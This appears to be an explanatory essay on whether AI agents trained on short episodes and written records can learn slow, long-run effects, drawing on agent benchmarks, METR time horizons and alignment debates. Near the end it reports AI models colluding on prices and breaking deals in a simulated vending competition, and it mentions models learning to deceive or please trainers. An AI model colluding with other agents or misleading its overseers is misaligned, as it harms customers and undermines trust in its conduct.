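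Agents that search for information need more context. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives its search agent 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With half that budget, the share of valid answers fell from 99.9% to 67%. During training with the smaller budget, searches repeatedly hit the limit, after which the agent's responses became much shorter and it used its search tools far less. The smaller budget kept the agent from learning what happens after 64,000 tokens and also weakened its incentive to carry out long searches.

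*KLong* (2026) describes tasks that can take more than 12 hours, and considers ordinary reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible for them. Its agent first learns by imitating long records that have been split into pieces. It then trains with reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit than the last, much like the gradual lengthening that Christiano described.

Twelve hours is less than a hundredth of the 1,800 opening hours in which steady overcharging halves the grocery's goodwill. But an episode's length in tokens or computing hours doesn't determine how much simulated time it covers. If a simulator ran through each day of trade in two minutes, a 12-hour episode would cover a whole year, long enough for goodwill to halve twice before the reset. Goodwill would fall only in the way the simulator's designer had assumed, however.

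## How much can written records of the long run make up for short episodes?

One written sentence can cover more time than any training episode. Suppose an old trade journal reports that a shop called Harrow's raised its prices in 1931, and that by 1933 half its regular customers were buying their bread elsewhere. That sentence connects a price with a change in goodwill two years later, a connection missing from the grocery's one-hour records. A journalist can also notice and name a cause, such as loyalty, that no sensor in the grocery measures.

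A language model learns from such sentences by predicting each piece of text from what comes before it. It can better predict that the regulars went elsewhere if it has learned that people stop going to shops that overcharge. Training therefore directly penalizes some errors about the long run, even though the model only predicts the next piece of text. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model may already have learned a good deal about processes that none of its episodes will contain.

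tailcalled's 2022 post on the scale problem noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already fairly good at problems with long timescales. The post's explanation was that people's descriptions compress events and pick out the factors that matter over the period described. tailcalled thought GPT-3's understanding was superficial, and that the model-based reinforcement learning of the time had no good way to absorb such knowledge. But new methods would probably appear, and they might eliminate the scale problem altogether.

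Christiano made a similar argument in a discussion with the computer scientist Boaz Barak. He wrote that language models understand quite a bit about how the world changes over long periods, despite their short-range training, and can reasonably judge what an action would eventually lead to. He expected that engineers could quickly fine-tune them to pursue distant goals. He made an exception for complex mental abilities that don't help a model predict text, since training doesn't favor them.

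### What reading is worth in Ashby and Barton

A program can't learn from independent hours whether it is in Ashby or in Barton, where customers remember yesterday's price. If it initially assigns a 25% probability to being in Barton, its best choice is the high price, which earns an expected £33 an hour, compared with £32.50 for the low price.

Reading can change that probability. The low price is better if the probability is above about 27%, so a few articles about shops that lost their regulars could easily reverse the decision. If the articles raised the probability to 90%, the low price would earn £39 an hour on average and the high price £25.20.

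But the episodes can't check a belief that came from reading. If the town is really Ashby, the program will go on charging the wrong price.

### Language models as simulators

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the responses of text-based environments. Each model received the record of an environment so far and an agent's next action, and had to predict exactly how the environment would respond. The study compared large general models with a small one (7 billion parameters) trained on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment. This comparison indicates how much general reading teaches a model about a particular environment. The percentages of exactly correct predictions were:

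| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model trained on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| School science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79% |

Claude, a large model trained on general text, predicted more than half of the outcomes correctly in three of the four environments. A much smaller model trained on direct experience predicted nearly all of them correctly in the first two, where the rules are strict and it received a full description of the starting state. The gap probably overstates how much Claude didn't know, because a correct prediction in different words counted as wrong. The three examples may have taught Claude the environment's phrasing as much as its rules.

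Li and colleagues also tested rollouts by having agents attempt tasks inside the trained model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded on average 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. The figure was 91% for science experiments, 92% for text adventures and 67% for shopping. In the shopping environment, the model had to invent the results of each product search, and it can't learn what one shop stocks from reading about shops in general. When the team began the rollouts with real search results, the figure for one agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

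The range of actions in the records also mattered. A weaker agent tends to take actions that a skilled one never would, and a science model trained only on a skilled agent's records reached only 49% for one such weaker agent. Training on the same total number of episodes from four different agents raised this to 81%.

These impressive rollouts are evidence that a language model can keep track of objects and events over many steps. A forecast of the grocery would also have to account for goodwill, which takes effect more slowly than anything in a simulated kitchen.

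Reinforcement learning can also train these predictions. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a language model predicts what the environment will do next and earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened, and 0 otherwise. This rewards the model for learning about things that its task reward ignores. On household tasks, this training raised a small model's success rate from 13% to 33% without any reward for completing a task. Training the same model to reproduce the environment's responses word for word reduced its success rate to 3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success reached 81%, and adding the prediction training beforehand raised that to 88%.

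The method scores one step at a time, and the tasks lasted at most 30 steps. Training this way can improve an agent's knowledge of what happens within an episode, but the agent still depends on written records for anything that takes longer.

### Running a company for 500 days

A model that correctly predicts the effects of the 1929 crash may have memorized them. To test whether it can predict something new, researchers need events that nobody has written about. They can use questions from forecasting tournaments, which cover events that haven't happened yet, or they can simulate an invented world.

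In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash it has at the end. The agent writes programs to study the company's records, set prices, buy advertising and pay for research. Every simulated week, the testing software clears the agent's history, except for a file of notes that the agent keeps for itself.

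The customers belong to 26 groups with different hidden preferences. The agent never sees how satisfied they are, but their satisfaction changes the company's reputation, and reputation changes how many new customers arrive. This is much like the grocery's goodwill. Customers' tastes, the economy and the competition also change during the run. A language model has been trained on a lot of writing about start-ups, so it can predict that unhappy customers will leave, but it has to discover for itself how quickly NovaMind's customers do.

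Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each.

| Decision-maker | Runs ending in bankruptcy | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |

The other twelve models finished their best runs with less than $80,000, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. All runs used the same random seed, so the rankings might differ with another set of random events.

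The simple fixed rules that beat every model keep prices constant, concentrate advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjust computing capacity to recent use. But the team found the best version by searching through many possible settings, so the rules presumably reflect the results of many full-length simulated runs, whereas each model had to learn during its only attempt.

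The better models learned about slow variables during their runs. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that sorted customers by when they had joined and counted how many were still paying. On one subscription plan, 3% of the customers it labelled loyal cancelled when their bills came, compared with 48% of those it labelled marginal. The program used these rates to forecast the next week's revenue. The model could have got the idea of hidden loyalty from reading, but it had to get the rates from NovaMind's records. An agent that combines the two needs much less experience than one that has to invent the idea of loyalty first.

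Even so, Claude Opus 4.8's company had no customers left by about the middle of that run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had none by day 420. That doesn't necessarily mean either model misunderstood its customers, because the score depends only on the final cash. An agent can score well by building up a company early and then letting it run down.

Each week, the agents also forecast how much cash they would have four weeks later. Early in the simulation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. But cash over four weeks depends heavily on the agent's own spending plans, so an agent could forecast it fairly well without understanding reputation.

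The task was much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the competitor, so a large part of the difficulty comes from the changing market. When the team shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model finished with more than its starting cash. The length of the run is therefore not the only problem, although a new company might need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends.

### Forecasting the same company

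*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used records from the NovaMind simulation to test how well a model predicts a company's future, separately from how well it manages the company. The model received the company's history and a list of future actions, then forecast the company's cash, subscribers, business customers and unresolved complaints. The scores below are out of 100.

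| Forecaster | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| Statistical time-series model | 83.8 | 72.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2, not trained on the simulation | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Language model trained on the simulation, rolled out one step at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

One step ahead, a forecast of no change scores almost as well as any other method. Ten steps ahead, GPT-5.2 scores 10 points higher than this forecast. Some of that gain must come from extending trends in the history it was given, since a statistical model that doesn't use language gains 7 points. The text GPT-5.2 was trained on may therefore add as little as 3 points. Training on the simulation with the best method adds another 12.

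In that method, the model writes a description of the company's current state and then lists, in a single pass, the changes that each action would cause. An ordinary program applies the changes. The model never receives its own predicted states as new input, which limits compounding error. To check this, the team inserted a false statement into the description that the company was losing $5,000 a week. This error reduced the score by an average of 11.1 points for a comparable model that used a rollout, but by only 1.7 points for the new method.

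The most revealing test was whether the models captured the effects of actions. The team simulated three continuations of one history: aggressive growth, cost cutting and a control. If a model captured those effects, its forecast for cost cutting would be closer to the cost-cutting outcome than to the other two. After an adjustment for how well a forecaster that ignored the actions would do, only the new method passed, and by a small margin. Two simpler language models trained on the same records did significantly worse than the forecaster that ignored actions.

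A model can thus forecast a company fairly well by continuing its trends and still be useless for choosing between strategies. The grocery needs to know how goodwill would respond to a different price, which is the hardest part to learn.

### What nobody wrote down

Some knowledge never gets into text because the people who have it can't put it into words. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen has pointed out that people have probably written billions of words about the decisions of chief executives, but that descriptions of fetching a cup of coffee leave out most of the physics, because nobody knows what their body is doing. Likewise, a grocer may notice that a regular customer is about to stop coming, but be unable to explain how they can tell. tailcalled suspected that evolution gives people an advantage here, because it has shaped expectations that children inherit without anyone having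 to write them down.

Text also leaves out slow effects that nobody has measured. A model trained on everything published before 1920 would have read a great deal about smoking but almost nothing about it causing lung cancer. It would also learn people's mistakes. If foresters had only compared warm sites with cool ones, they would have written in their textbooks that warmth makes ponderosa pines grow faster, and a language model would repeat the mistake. Gradual failures also get less attention, so a shop that loses one customer a week until it closes is less likely to appear in a business book than one that collapses in a scandal.

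The argument for learning from text is stronger for rare events, though records help most when the next crisis resembles an old one. In the discussion of tailcalled's post, one commenter observed that a system trained on centuries of market records would know about crashes that no living trader had seen. Another replied that generals have studied every earlier war and still make new mistakes in the next one.

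AI systems may also change the processes that people have written about. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

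Many books describe price-fixing, so the models may have been repeating a pattern learned from text. But no historical record describes what happens to a town over ten years when programs set the prices in all its shops. As more shops use such programs, the history of human shopkeepers becomes a less reliable guide, and a model that learned from that history might not detect the difference within an hour.

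### Does a longer horizon make training more expensive?

If text can't supply everything, it matters how hard the rest is to learn from experience. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. One of its most important quantities was the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. Predicting the next word takes only a moment's reading, while running a company might take months of experience.

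A common view is that the amount of training needed to learn a skill rises in proportion to the skill's horizon. If so, a skill with a one-year horizon would take about 500,000 times as much training as one with a one-minute horizon. In at least one toy experiment, the number of samples needed rose linearly with the horizon.

Barak suggested that, as a first approximation, a system with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 billion rounds of evaluation and adjustment. If each evaluation took a year, a million copies working at once would need 100,000 years.

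Carlsmith, a philosopher who has studied how AI systems might come to deceive their trainers, likewise concluded that there isn't enough time to train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profits. Trainers could instead reward short-term behaviour that they judge likely to have good results later. The model might then learn to please the trainers, who would themselves need an accurate idea of the long run.

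Christiano agreed with Barak that AI systems will be worse at complex skills that can only be judged over long periods. But he thought that most long-range planning consists of short-range reasoning about long-range questions. For example, a grocer might spend an afternoon deciding whether to open a second store, estimating the rent, considering what rivals will do, and checking the sums. A trainer could judge each of those steps within minutes, and the system could learn how towns change from reading. On this view, a system can make plans for a decade even if none of its training episodes lasts more than an afternoon.

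He left open the important question of how much thinking really has a long horizon. It might take months to find out whether a new concept was worth forming, or whether a way of organising a subject led to a deep understanding of it. If a good forecast of the grocery required a concept that nobody had yet written about, short-range reasoning might never produce that concept.

### Is long-term strategy worth learning?

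In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence would bring little advantage in long-term strategy, however cheap the training. They reasoned that companies and countries contain many people who react to one another unpredictably. Beyond some point, the system becomes chaotic, and even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

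Barak and Edelman imagined a competition between a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers and a firm in which AI does everything. The human executive can check an adviser's suggestion, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, against measurable results. An AI chief executive's advantage would have to come from strategies too complicated to explain, which the firm would have to follow blindly for years. They saw little evidence that such strategies would work.

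They cited test scores from the Swedish army as one piece of evidence. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. These scores show who gets the jobs, but not what a much cleverer executive would achieve. Edelman later accepted that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest.

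The NovaMind simulation partly supports both sides. A rule of thumb beat every language model, as their argument would suggest. But Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the rule of thumb earned. Even if that estimate is far too high, a much better strategy still seems possible. The simulation follows fixed mechanisms, so it is probably more predictable than a real market.

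The argument from chaos also applies to some variables much more than others. We can't forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but we can forecast that July in Stockholm will be warmer than January. Similarly, an agent may be unable to predict which customers will leave the grocery, but it can predict that goodwill will halve after 180 days of overcharging. An accurate model of that decline would give the agent an advantage without requiring an elaborate strategy.

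Gwern doubted the assumption that performance must fall as tasks get longer. Theoretical limits on learning do grow with a task's length, but they usually measure how far the learner falls short of a perfect strategy, which may itself do better with more time. A chess grandmaster can lose a one-minute game that he would win at normal speed. Gwern could also imagine an AI chief executive that guided a company for years by email but couldn't fetch a visitor a coffee, because far more text exists about the first job than the second. Written records would then more than make up for short episodes, since they would make some of the longest tasks easier than some of the shortest.

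### What METR's time horizons measure

The most widely cited measurements of task length come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

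METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If training cost had to rise in proportion to the length of the task, it would have grown about seventeenfold a year. Spending on AI has grown quickly, but far less than that, so better algorithms would have had to make up the difference. More likely, a long programming task has a short horizon in Cotra's sense. A programmer on a 16-hour task gets error messages every few minutes, so a person or a model can find out whether a step was right long before the task ends. This explanation fits Christiano's view, and Gwern's doubts about treating duration as a barrier.

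However, we can learn little about slow dynamics from these measurements. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and the software in a 16-hour task doesn't change on its own while the model works on it, as a grocery's customers do when they lose patience or move away. Pricing is the grocery's central decision, but a shopkeeper can change the price of a loaf in under a minute. By METR's measure, that makes it a shorter task than those GPT-4 could complete half the time in 2023, even though the right price depends on what customers will do over the next 180 days.
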